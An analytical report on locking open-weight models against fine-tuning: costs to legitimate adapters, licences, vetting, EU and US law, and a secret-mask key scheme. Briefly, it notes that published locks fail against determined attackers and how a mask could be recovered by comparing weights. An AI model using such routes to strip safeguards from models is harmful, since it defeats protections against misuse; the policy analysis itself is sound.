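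Download counts also include automatic downloads, because some software fetches a model whenever its developers run a test. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, which repeatedly downloads a small, old model that hardly anyone uses. They counted at most one download per user per day to reduce this problem, but still describe downloads as "at best proxies for real usage".

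A single download can also serve 10,000 hospital employees or nobody. If the clinic trains a model on its own letters and never uploads it, no count includes the model or its benefit. A speech recogniser like Condado's may have only one user and still be worth a great deal. The totals also include models that people retrained to remove safeguards, some of which do more harm than good.

The counts also include many models that developers are unlikely to lock. The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion weights, but the median had 406 million. Models that small are of little use to someone planning an attack, so developers have little safety reason to lock them. If developers locked only their most capable models, much of the activity on Hugging Face would continue.

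A user's loss is the difference between what the fine-tuned model would save and what the best alternative would save, after subtracting the cost of each. Suppose a fine-tuned model would save a clinic $10,000 worth of doctors' time and cost $500 to make, while a better prompt would save $9,000 and cost nothing. A lock that ruled out fine-tuning would cost the clinic $500, not $10,000. The total loss across users therefore depends on how good their alternatives are.

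### Prompts and documents

The cheapest alternative to fine-tuning is a better prompt, with clearer instructions and a few worked examples. In Google DeepMind's experiment with impaired speech, adding a speaker's recordings to the prompt worked nearly as well as training a personal model, but Google had already fine-tuned the prompted model on many other speakers.

Long prompts also require extra computation each time they are used. If the clinic put 20 past letters of 500 tokens each into every prompt, its model would process an extra 10,000 tokens for each new letter. After 4,500 new letters, this would have used as much computation as the clinic's half-hour of fine-tuning. Software can avoid most of this by storing its intermediate results for the repeated examples, which takes some memory.

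Retrieval is a more elaborate form of prompting. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. This suits facts that change or that users need to check, such as a hospital's drug list or a country's statutes. When a law changes, someone only has to replace a document.

In the Bangladeshi legal study, every model received the relevant provisions in its prompt. Fine-tuning greatly improved the smallest model on one English test but did not detectably improve the largest model overall. Retrieval may therefore replace training when a model can already read and reason about the documents, although a working system also has to find the right documents.

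Neither alternative helps much when the model lacks the skill. A model that can't read Acholi won't learn it from a few Acholi documents, and a speech recogniser can't learn from a transcript how Condado pronounces a word. Even the largest model in the Bangladeshi study needed training to stop it drifting into English.

Both alternatives would work on a locked model because they only involve running it, but they would be less effective if the lock made the model slower or less accurate. For example, the clinic might use retrieval to make up for losing fine-tuning, but find that the locked model understood the documents less well.

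### Training on someone else's servers

With hosted fine-tuning, a customer uploads examples and a company trains a model on them. The company can inspect the data and refuse suspicious requests. A developer could therefore lock the weights it publishes and still offer training to some legitimate users. However, hosted services can close or change at short notice.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages, according to its *Deprecations*. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. In July it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to start new training either.

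Existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. OpenAI has given three months' notice that the last day for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will be January 14, 2027. It recommends replacing them with GPT-6 Luna, but by then nobody will be able to fine-tune it through the self-serve platform. A clinic that had trained GPT-4.1 on its letters would have to start again with prompts or switch to another provider.

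OpenAI will also shut down its hosted version of Whisper in February 2027. That won't affect Condado, who has the open weights on his own computer.

Google still offers hosted training. Google Cloud recommends fine-tuning its Gemini models for classification, fact extraction, simple summaries and similar tasks. These resemble the narrow medical and legal tasks that gained most from training. But the newest models may not be available for training at first. A customer asked on Google's developer forum, in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, what to do about a service that ran on fine-tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google planned to shut that model down on June 17, 2026, and did not yet offer fine-tuning for any Gemini 3 model. It seems to have added this since, because Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* includes an example with Gemini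 3.5 Flash.

Several services also train open-weight models for users who lack the hardware. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Llama 3.1. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announces that the company's training service of the same name is open to everyone and has added Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. The company's *Model Lineup* also includes models from Alibaba, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. Few users could train the largest of these models on their own machines, even without a lock.

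But these services depend on other developers' published weights. If Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, locked its next model, Thinking Machines would face the same lock as everyone else unless Moonshot gave it an unlocked copy. If locks became general, many hosted services would weaken just as users came to need them more. Most of the surviving services would belong to the model developers, which could set the price and decide which uses to allow.

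Hosted training is also no help to the many hospitals and law firms that can't send their records to a company.

### Unlocked rivals and older models

A user who can't train one model can often train another. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company released Inkling in July 2026 and published its full weights. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, the company said that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today" but promoted it as a good base for customisation. Willison names Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma 4 as other open-weight options from the United States.

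Thinking Machines earns money from fine-tuning, which gives it a reason to publish models that people can adapt. But it could also lock the public weights so that customers had to fine-tune through Tinker. Competition makes this less likely, because customers could switch to an unlocked model of similar quality.

How much users would lose by switching models depends on their field. Without Qwen, the teams working on African languages and Chinese court cases would have lost between 5 and 14 points, while people with impaired speech would lose little at first if they stayed with older speech recognisers.

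A locked model can also write training data for an unlocked one. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used text generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the last phase of Inkling's training. The Chinese legal team used reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 to train a much smaller Qwen model. Both projects only had to run the models that wrote the text, so locking those models would not have stopped either project. This method works only if the locked model already has the knowledge the user wants to pass on, and attackers could use it too.

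### A worked example

Nobody knows how much most adaptation projects are worth, so the following figures are invented. They show how a higher training cost leads to lost projects and value.

Suppose every project costs 1 unit without a lock, and let r be the project's value divided by that cost. The ratios range from 1 to 100 and have a log-uniform distribution, which means that as many projects fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. The density of projects at ratio r is

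f(r) = 1 / (r · ln 100)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each project's net value is r − 1, and the average net value is

∫ (r − 1) · f(r) dr, from 1 to 100 = (99 − ln 100) / ln 100 = 20.5

A lock with locking factor κ raises the cost of every project from 1 to κ. Users drop the projects that are worth less than κ, and the share they drop is

∫ f(r) dr, from 1 to κ = ln κ / ln 100

In Apple's main test, the locked model needed at least 6.4 times the computation. With κ = 6.4, users would drop ln 6.4 / ln 100, or 40%, of projects.

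The lost value has two parts. A dropped project loses its whole net value, r − 1. A project that goes ahead loses the extra cost, κ − 1. The average loss is therefore

∫ (r − 1) · f(r) dr, from 1 to κ + ∫ (κ − 1) · f(r) dr, from κ to 100

= [(κ − 1 − ln κ) + (κ − 1) · ln(100/κ)] / ln 100

For κ = 6.4, this is (3.54 + 14.84) / 4.61, or 4.0 units. That is 19.5% of the original 20.5.

Users drop 40% of projects but lose only about a fifth of the net value, because the dropped projects were worth little more than they cost. A user who gives up a project worth 5 units loses 4, while a user who goes ahead with one worth 50 spends an extra 5.4 on computing. Dropped projects account for less than 4 percentage points of the total loss, and extra computing bills for nearly 16.

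With κ = 2, the same formulas show that 15% of projects are dropped and 4.5% of net value is lost. The table also includes two higher factors from the same Apple test, 25 for well-optimised software and 109 for unoptimised code. The last two columns use different assumptions.

| Locking factor | Projects dropped if everyone can pay | Net value lost if everyone can pay | Net value lost if 30% of projects have small budgets | Net value lost if everyone can pay and has a good unlocked rival |
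|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| 6.4 | 40% | 19.5% | 43.6% | 13.0% |
| 25 | 70% | 57% | 70% | 21% |
| 109 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 21% |

### Valuable projects without money

The basic calculation assumes that anyone with a worthwhile project can pay for it. But a charity's project may be worth a hundred times its cost to the people it serves, even if neither they nor the charity can pay for it. The column on small budgets therefore assumes that 30% of projects, with the same range of ratios, belong to users who can spend at most 3 units.

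With κ = 2, these users can still afford to train their models, and the loss stays at 4.5%. With κ = 6.4, they have to abandon all of their projects, including the most valuable. The total loss becomes

0.7 × 19.5% + 0.3 × 100% = 43.6%

If their projects were also better than average, with ratios from 10 to 100, the loss would be 55%. For users like these, a small rise in the locking factor can stop a project from going ahead. A small organisation like Sunbird AI might be able to afford $600 to train a locked model, but not $7,700.

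Alternatives reduce the loss. The last column shows the results if an unlocked rival would give every project 80% of its original value for 1 unit. With κ = 6.4, users whose projects have ratios above 27 still train the locked model, nearly all the others switch to the rival, and the loss falls to 13%. Even if the locked model were impossible to train, so that everyone had to use the rival or give up, the loss would be only 21%. The rival also protects users with small budgets, so including them raises the loss at κ = 6.4 from 13% to only about 15%.

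The last column applies only while at least one strong developer leaves its models unlocked.

The example treats computing as the whole cost of a project, so it exaggerates the effect on projects that spend most of their money collecting or checking data. If computing were a tenth of the cost, a locking factor of 6.4 would raise the total by only 54%, and 2.5% of the net value would be lost if everyone could pay. Even with computing at a tenth of the cost, a factor of 109 would multiply the total by 11.8 and destroy a third of the net value.

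In other ways the example is too optimistic. It assumes that a locked model can become as good as an unlocked one if the user pays enough, but in Apple's tests the locked model often fell short no matter how long it was trained. It also leaves out people who never train the model but get slower or less accurate answers. On the other hand, it doesn't count any harm the lock prevents.

### What economists have measured

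The best-known estimate of what open models could save concerns people who run them, not people who adapt them. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models and handles just under 1% of the market. Closed models processed 80% of the text, although they cost six times as much as open ones on average. Nagle and Yue looked for cases where an open model was cheaper and did better on standard tests than the closed model a customer had chosen. They estimated that switching in those cases would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025 if their results held across the whole market.

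This is a potential saving that customers have not made. It also leaves out the cost of switching, as Eastwood notes in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*. Nagle and Yue calculated a much smaller figure, $350 million to $1.23 billion, for the reverse case of moving current users of open models to closed ones.

A lock on training would leave most of the potential saving intact, because these customers only run the models. A lock that also slowed the model could reduce the saving. If the price rose in proportion to DLR-Lock's 2.35-fold slowdown on short prompts, an open model that had cost a sixth as much as a closed one would still cost only about two fifths as much.

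Nagle and Yue left fine-tuned models out of their analysis. They wrote in November 2025 that open models might be worth more as a basis for fine-tuning than the value they had measured, but that nobody had yet quantified this. No direct estimate seems to have appeared since.

*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) comes closer to the subject, but it models why companies publish open models, not what users gain. Jamison and Yu collected data on 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, including the number of derivatives developers made from each model every month. They also scored each model's openness, partly on how easily others could fine-tune it. According to the paper's model, the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to the company.

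Companies may accept that loss because they learn from the people who adapt their models. Other developers publish training methods and data, find faults and show which uses are popular, and the company can use this in its next model. Jamison and Yu estimate that having a hundred more developers build on a model is associated with a 0.05 rise in the quality of its successor, on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be a large improvement, since half of their observations were of models scoring below 0.17. But the evidence is weak, because the estimate comes from 62 pairs of models and is only marginally significant.

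If the effect is real, a general lock would also hurt the company that used it. Fewer people would adapt the model, the company would learn less from them, and later models might improve more slowly for everyone. A company might therefore prefer a targeted lock or no lock.

The loss may be smaller for the strongest models. In Jamison and Yu's results, greater openness brought more derivatives for most models but not for those that scored above about 0.43. They suggest that the best models are too large for most developers to train on their own computers. Locking a model with a trillion weights might therefore stop fewer projects than locking one with 8 billion, at least until training becomes cheaper.

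To estimate the loss directly, researchers would need a random sample of adaptation projects, including private ones. They would have to find out what each project cost, what its users would have done without it, and how much worse off they would have been. They would also have to count people who benefit without paying, such as the patients who receive the clinic's letters, because their gains don't appear in any company's revenue.

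## Can licences and vetting let legitimate users through?

Licences and vetting can let some legitimate users through, but only if the developer also gives them the unlocked weights or a key. A licence to fine-tune is of little use to a clinic whose copy of the model is locked. Vetting suits hospitals and universities better than small charities, and each approval increases the risk of a leak. In Europe, a developer that locks its model could also lose a legal exemption for open-source models.

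### Licences that forbid certain uses

The loosest arrangement is a licence that nobody has to apply for. Alibaba released Qwen 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model for any purpose if they keep the legal notices. The teams working on Ugandan and other African languages could download it and start training.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, the starting point for the Basque models, also allows adaptation but sets conditions. Anyone who distributes a derivative has to credit Llama and start the derivative's name with "Llama". Companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need a separate licence. Forbidden uses include weapons development and the unlicensed practice of medicine or law.

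If a user breaks these terms, Meta can end the licence and require the user to delete the model. But Meta can't see what people do with a model on their own computers, so it relies on complaints and public evidence, such as a derivative uploaded to Hugging Face, to find violations. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open release, concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Use restrictions therefore work best on organisations with a reputation and money to lose.

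To download MedGemma from Hugging Face, a user logs in and accepts Google's separate terms for its health models, and approval is automatic. Google tells developers in its documentation to validate and adapt the model for their own purpose, and not to let its raw output directly guide diagnosis or treatment. If Google locked a future version against fine-tuning, hospitals would find it much harder to adapt the model as Google advises.

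### A licence for a community's language

Some communities want to control who uses recordings of their language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, wrote a licence for this, named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings people have given it, not their owner. Outsiders need permission to use the material, and the benefits are supposed to return to Māori. One worry behind the licence is that a community could give its data away and later have to pay a foreign company for products made from it.

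A community like this might want to lock its own speech recogniser, so that anyone could run it but a company would find it harder to turn into a commercial product. With only a licence, the community would have to trust the company to comply or take it to court. But a general lock would also hinder a neighbouring community that wanted to adapt the recogniser to a related language, unless the guardian gave that community an unlocked copy.

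### Checking the user

Vetted access means checking users before granting access, rather than relying on their promises. The arrangements in the table range from no check to a full review. The last row describes how biobanks, which hold genetic and medical data, commonly vet researchers. A developer could copy that procedure for biological models.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the user supplies | What the user gets |
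|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 under Apache 2.0 | Nobody | Nothing | Weights |
| MedGemma | An automatic system | A login and acceptance of the terms | Weights |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | Personal details and acceptance of the terms | Weights |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI | Proof of identity, or a company's request for its team | Hosted models that refuse fewer security requests |
| Review on the biobank pattern | A committee | A research plan, an institution's signature and data-security arrangements | Restricted data, or in this case a restricted model |

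Logging in and accepting a licence takes minutes, while review by a committee can take weeks or months. The stricter arrangements also tend to give users less freedom. OpenAI's programme, which began in February 2026, covers models on the company's own servers, so an approved security team gets no weights to train.

A full review could work for the vaccine group in the earlier example, which needs the complete version of a protein model. The group probably has a university to sign for it, a biosafety officer and a plan it has already written for a funder. It could also wait a few weeks, since its project will last years.

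Identity checks are difficult even for a large company. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the country, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. Most of the users who lost access were ones the rule allowed.

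Anthropic could at least switch its models off and later switch them on again. A developer of open weights would have to vet people before they downloaded the model, and anyone who passed could then share it. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to verify their users' identities, "destroying the core of open access".

### A charity applies

Suppose two people without a lawyer run a charity for a minority language and want to adapt Llama 3.1. One of them enters a full legal name, date of birth, country, organisation and job title on Meta's Hugging Face form, then ticks a box to accept the licence and Meta's privacy policy. The form has no questions about the project, the charity's finances or its data security. It takes a few minutes to fill in, and an attacker could do so just as quickly with a false name.

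The charity will find the licence terms harder to deal with than the form. It may want its model to explain tenancy rights to people who speak only the minority language, but not know whether that counts as practising law without a licence. A lawyer could probably settle the question in an hour, but without one the charity has to drop the feature or take the risk. If its recordings come from a community with a licence like Te Hiku's, the charity also has to work out whether it may publish a model trained on them for others to modify.

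Suppose Meta locked the model and gave unlocked weights only to organisations that passed a biobank-style review. The charity could write a plan, but it would have no institution to sign the plan and no security staff. It could ask a university to partner with it, but that might delay the project and give the university a say in it. A well-funded attacker with a front company might submit an application that looks more respectable than the charity's.

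Even an accurate check can turn away many more legitimate users than attackers, because legitimate users far outnumber attackers. Suppose a hypothetical pool of 10,000 applicants includes 10 attackers, and the check stops 90% of attackers but wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else. The developer would stop 9 attackers and turn away about 500 legitimate users, and the remaining attacker would still get the unlocked weights.

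Leaks are another problem. If each of n approved users independently has a probability p of leaking the weights, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each approved user independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the unlocked weights, the chance of at least one leak is 10% with 100 users and 63% with 1,000. Once the weights leak, as those of Meta's first Llama model did, the lock protects nothing, because anyone can train the leaked copy. A developer can reduce this risk by approving few users, but if it serves most of the people who need to adapt the model, it is unlikely to keep the unlocked weights secret for long.

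Developers could avoid much of this by not vetting people who want low-risk models. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release, with each model's openness based on a rigorous risk assessment. A small speech recogniser could then stay open to everyone, and only users of the most dangerous models would face a review. The charity would need a review only if no model in the open tier was good enough for its language.

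### Would a locked model still be open source?

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. They must also get the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data, in the form best suited to modification.

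A locked model would probably fail this test. If the developer keeps an unlocked copy for its own training, that copy is plainly the better form for modification. The organisation's older definition for software similarly rules out source code that a programmer has deliberately made hard to read. A permissive licence wouldn't change the result, because the lock would still keep users from making the modifications it permits.

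Most open-weight models already fail the definition for another reason. The Open Source Initiative argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that weights alone don't give people what they need to use, study, share and modify a system. It also reports that five of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla study have licences it has approved. Approval covers only a licence's legal terms, so a developer could lock a model and still truthfully advertise an approved licence. Users like the clinic would need to look for a separate statement about whether the model is locked.

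### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act requires companies that place general-purpose models on the European market to write technical documentation for the authorities and for firms that build on the model, but open-source models can be exempt. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, to qualify, a model must have public weights and a free and open-source licence that permits "the access, usage, modification, and distribution of the model". Developers of qualifying models who are based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

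It is unclear whether a locked model meets these conditions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret them in detail, but the conditions listed there for the exemption do not mention locks.

A developer could argue that the exemption depends on legal rights, and that a lock takes none away. The guidelines define a licence as a grant of permissions, and modification as everyone's right to alter the model "without any payment requirements or other restrictions". The developer could add that a model doesn't lose its open-source status because a charity can't afford the processors to train it. The French consultancy inno3 calls the Act's definition minimalist, since it guarantees neither access to the training data nor that the model can be replicated in practice.

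The developer may still fail a different condition of the exemption. According to the European Commission, developers must publish the weights and related information in a format that "enables access, usage, modification, and distribution of the model". A SpecDef model seems not to meet this condition, because ordinary training breaks down on it. Exempting such a model also seems to conflict with the exemption's purpose, which is partly to support research and innovation. DLR-Lock is a closer case, since users can still train the model at a higher cost.

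The developer's position gets weaker if it adds terms to protect the lock:

- If the licence forbids users to remove the lock, it restricts modification. The Commission's view is that a licence without the right to modify is not free and open source.
- If the developer sells access to an unlocked version, it is in effect charging for modification. The guidelines do allow paid "premium versions", but only if free and open access to the model is guaranteed.
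- If the developer gives unlocked weights only to researchers or non-commercial users, the locked version may still qualify but the unlocked one will not, because the guidelines exclude licences limited to such uses.

A targeted lock would be easier to defend than a general one. The guidelines let a licence restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't unfairly target particular users. A developer could argue that a lock against training in virology does the same thing by technical means. That argument doesn't work for a general lock, because it hinders the clinic's fine-tuning for its letters as much as it hinders fine-tuning for an attack.

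The same guidelines would disqualify some licences that people commonly call open. They rule out the exemption for licences that set extra terms for companies above a certain number of users, as the Llama 3.1 licence does. Developers may verify users for safety, provided they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. But if a developer collects personal data for any purpose beyond the model's security, the Commission treats that as a form of payment. A form like Meta's could therefore put the exemption at risk if the developer also used the answers for marketing.

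The exemption matters little for the most capable models. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk" and don't qualify for it, however open they are. Developers would also have the strongest safety reasons to lock these models. They can count a lock towards their separate duty to reduce the risks, which gives them a mild legal reason to add one, although the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for removing a model from the category. Developers of smaller models have a mild reason not to add a lock, because they might lose the exemption.

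The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive interpretation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

### When the person who modifies a model takes on duties

Under the guidelines on the Act, a person who modifies a model, for example by fine-tuning it, normally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If every derivative counted as a new model, the language charity would have to meet the same duties as Alibaba.

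The clinic's fine-tuning is far below the one-third threshold. If the developer trained the base model on ten trillion tokens, a third would be about 3.3 trillion, and the clinic uses 15 million. Even someone who exceeded the threshold would have to document only the changes and the new training data.

Users who don't know and can't estimate how much computation the original model took to train apply a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. The African-language version of Qwen took about 2.1 × 10²¹ operations to train, counting six operations per parameter per token, which is 6% of that threshold.

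A lock could push a project towards the threshold. In Apple's tests, the larger of the two locked Qwen models took at least 13.3 times as much computation to fine-tune as the unlocked original. At that rate, the African-language project would reach 84% of the fixed threshold, and at 16 times, the project would cross it. The team would then take on a provider's duties even though it had changed the model no more than it would have without the lock. This would rarely happen, because most teams can roughly estimate the computation used to train the original model and would then be far below the one-third limit. But the Commission chose computation as a sign of how much a model has changed, and a lock makes computation a poor measure of that change.

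Anyone whose changes to a model that already counts as a systemic risk exceed the limit takes on the heavier duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. With hosted fine-tuning, it may be less clear who made the changes. The Commission suggests control of the weights may be an important factor.

### The American debate over open weights

Americans were already arguing about whether to restrict open-weight models in early 2024, when a federal agency asked the public about their risks and benefits. The argument intensified again in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), this followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones. Some officials reportedly considered barring US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and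 many others responded with the letter that Microsoft hosts, which urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that more than 270 organisations had signed it by August 3.

The government's first response favoured open models. In August the administration completed a framework under which makers of the most capable closed models voluntarily submit them for testing before release. Open models made by US companies are exempt, the Wall Street Journal reported (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). By mid-October the administration still had not published the framework, and Conner listed which models it covers as an open question (2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*).

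US Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Another bill in Congress would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

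Hardly anyone in this debate defends a complete ban on open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in a July statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the company has never advocated one, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, because developers of open weights can't easily monitor misuse or withdraw a model. He also disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders, arguing that in biology an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years. Anthropic sells closed models, so critics have accused it of protecting its business. An essay in Tech Policy Press makes a similar case to Amodei's, calling bans "a terrible idea" but arguing that open models should not escape duties to reduce risk.

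Mandatory testing could make locks common even if no law required them. Suppose a regulator tested how dangerous an open model became after hostile fine-tuning. A developer whose model failed could keep the weights private, filter the training data and retrain, or add a lock and hope to pass. The lock would often be the cheapest option for the developer, but it would burden legitimate users such as clinics. The regulator would therefore need to test the lock against determined attackers, since most published targeted locks have failed such tests, and measure how it affects harmless fine-tuning.

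The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits the US government's power to stop people from publishing. Computer scientists use source code to explain ideas to one another, but a person can't read a model's weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, concludes that weights mainly serve as instructions for machines and so don't get general protection. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

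An essay in Lawfare, a legal and national-security publication, argues instead that language models have a strong claim to be speech because developers make them out of human expression. On that view, courts would apply strict scrutiny, so the government would have to show that a restriction was narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) treats the question as unsettled but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

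A law requiring locks would also raise the question of whether weights are speech. If they are, the government would be ordering publishers to alter what they publish, and a general lock would be hard to call narrowly designed. If weights are more like machine parts, the law would be closer to one requiring a safety guard on a saw. In either case, a developer could lock its own model without raising a First Amendment problem, because the amendment restrains the government, not private companies.

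Most governments, universities and public-interest groups will never be able to build a frontier model from scratch. An essay in Just Security predicts that they will build on open models and adapt them to local languages and laws. If the United States shut down its open-weight development, they would probably turn to Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as already the global default and proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights.

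Dependence on Chinese models worries people too. Another essay in Lawfare compares them to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese firms supplied to poorer countries. Ethiopia, for example, then needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. Open weights should make such dependence easier to escape, because a country can keep its copy of a model and change it. A general lock would prevent it from making those changes. A health ministry could still run a locked model on its own computers, but it would need the foreign developer's help to teach it a local language or correct a dangerous answer, and it might have to pass foreign vetting to get that help.

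## Can a technical key open a locked model for some users only?

A technical key can let chosen users train a locked model, but no published design does this well. The key built for a general adaptation lock repairs only part of the damage the lock does, and its designers tested it on a model with very little training. Other designs mostly control who can run a model or distribute an adapter. If the developer has already vetted a user, an ordinary unlocked copy works better than any of these keys.

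### A secret list of trained weights

Private Mask Pre-Training, the lock from Wang and colleagues, has to go in while the developer is making the model:

1. The developer starts with random weights and trains them briefly on a small sample of text. At each step, the software ranks every weight by the size of its correction and marks the top 70%.
2. Once the marked set has stayed at least 99% the same for five steps, the developer fixes it. This list is the mask.
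3. The developer pretrains the model on the full text but changes only the marked weights. The other 30% keep their random starting values, though they still take part in every calculation.
4. The developer publishes all the weights and keeps the mask secret.

The clinic can run the published model like any other. If it has the mask, it can fine-tune only the marked weights. Without the mask, it can't tell which weights are marked, so it changes them all, including the 30% that the rest of the model learned to work around.

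The choice of weights matters. When Wang and colleagues marked a random 70% instead, outsiders could fine-tune the model more successfully on most tasks.

### Why disturbing the untrained weights hurts

The argument concerns the model's error on its pretraining text, L. Let θ be the published weights, g the correction that fine-tuning calls for and η the step size. After one step, the error is approximately

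L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η · (∇L · g) + (η² / 2) · gᵀHg

∇L is the slope of the error at the published weights, and H is a table of the error's curvatures. Pretraining has brought the slope to zero for the marked weights. Wang and colleagues assume that it has also left the error nearly flat around them, but that the error still curves upwards around the unmarked weights. Any step that moves the unmarked weights therefore adds to the last term.

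Suppose the curvature is 0.1 in a marked direction and 10 in an unmarked one. Moving a distance of 0.1 in the marked direction adds ½ × 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.0005, to the error. Moving the same distance in the unmarked direction adds 0.05, a hundred times as much.

Fine-tuning could still work despite this argument. Nobody has optimised the unmarked weights, so the slope there is usually not zero, and the middle term could reduce the error. That term is proportional to η and the curvature term to η², so the middle term matters more when steps are small. The argument is also about pretraining text, whereas the clinic cares about its letters and might accept a model that got slightly worse at everything else.

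The experiments are better evidence. Wang and colleagues tried three common learning rates and longer training, but neither change removed the gap between the locked and unlocked models.

### What the lock and the key achieved

The main test used a model with 1.1 billion weights. Wang and colleagues pretrained one copy normally and one with the mask, then fine-tuned all the weights of each on standard English tests. The table shows accuracy for an outsider without the mask.

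| Test | Unlocked, before fine-tuning | Locked, before | Unlocked, after | Locked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI: does this sentence answer the question? | 50.6% | 50.7% | 79.4% | 63.8% |
| MNLI: does one sentence support or contradict another, or neither? | 36.8% | 32.8% | 71.2% | 59.5% |
| SST-2: is this film review positive? | 50.7% | 50.8% | 83.1% | 76.0% |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 52.7% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 46.6% |

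The lock more than halved the improvement from fine-tuning on QNLI, from 29 points to 13. On MNLI, it reduced the improvement only from 34 points to 27. Adapters didn't bypass the lock either. On QNLI, the unlocked model reached 78.7% with adapters, and the locked one reached 62.5%.

Key holders matched or beat outsiders on every test. But Wang and colleagues say the mask can only "partially mitigate" the damage. Their chart compares key holders with outsiders, not with people fine-tuning an ordinary model, so the clinic can't tell how much quality it would lose even with the key. The lock did the most damage on QNLI, which isn't among the four tests where the key helped most. Some of the loss may also come from training fewer weights, and a key can't reverse that part.

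These models had hardly any training. Pretraining took 20,000 steps, each with 32 passages of 256 tokens:

20,000 × 32 × 256 = 163,840,000 tokens

That is about one token for every seven weights. Training on that much text would take 45 minutes on the processor assumed for the clinic, by the six-operations rule. Yu and colleagues used 150 times as much text just to adapt existing models to African languages.

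Both models had so little training that they scored close to chance on most of the tests before fine-tuning, so the results barely test the claim that the lock preserves a model's abilities. The theory also applies poorly to these models, because it assumes that extensive training has flattened the error around the marked weights. The lock might be stronger or weaker on a fully trained model. Testing this would be expensive, because the developer has to choose the mask before pretraining and would therefore have to train a new model from scratch.

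### How the mask could get out

The mask needs one bit per weight, so its file is about 140 megabytes for this model and would be one gigabyte for a model with 8 billion weights. Anyone who has the file can easily copy it.

A key holder could also leak the mask without sharing that file. Training with the mask changes only the marked weights, so if a language charity published its fine-tuned model, anyone could compare it with the public model and recover most of the mask from the weights that had changed. The charity could try to hide the pattern by making small random changes to the other weights, but those changes are supposed to damage the model. Otherwise it would have to keep the model private, which would make it of little use to the community it was meant for.

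The unmarked weights could reveal the mask too, because they still have their starting values. Software generates these values from a number called a seed, so somebody who knew the seed and the setup could regenerate them and look for weights that had never changed. Wang and colleagues used 42, a popular choice. A developer relying on this lock would need a secret seed.

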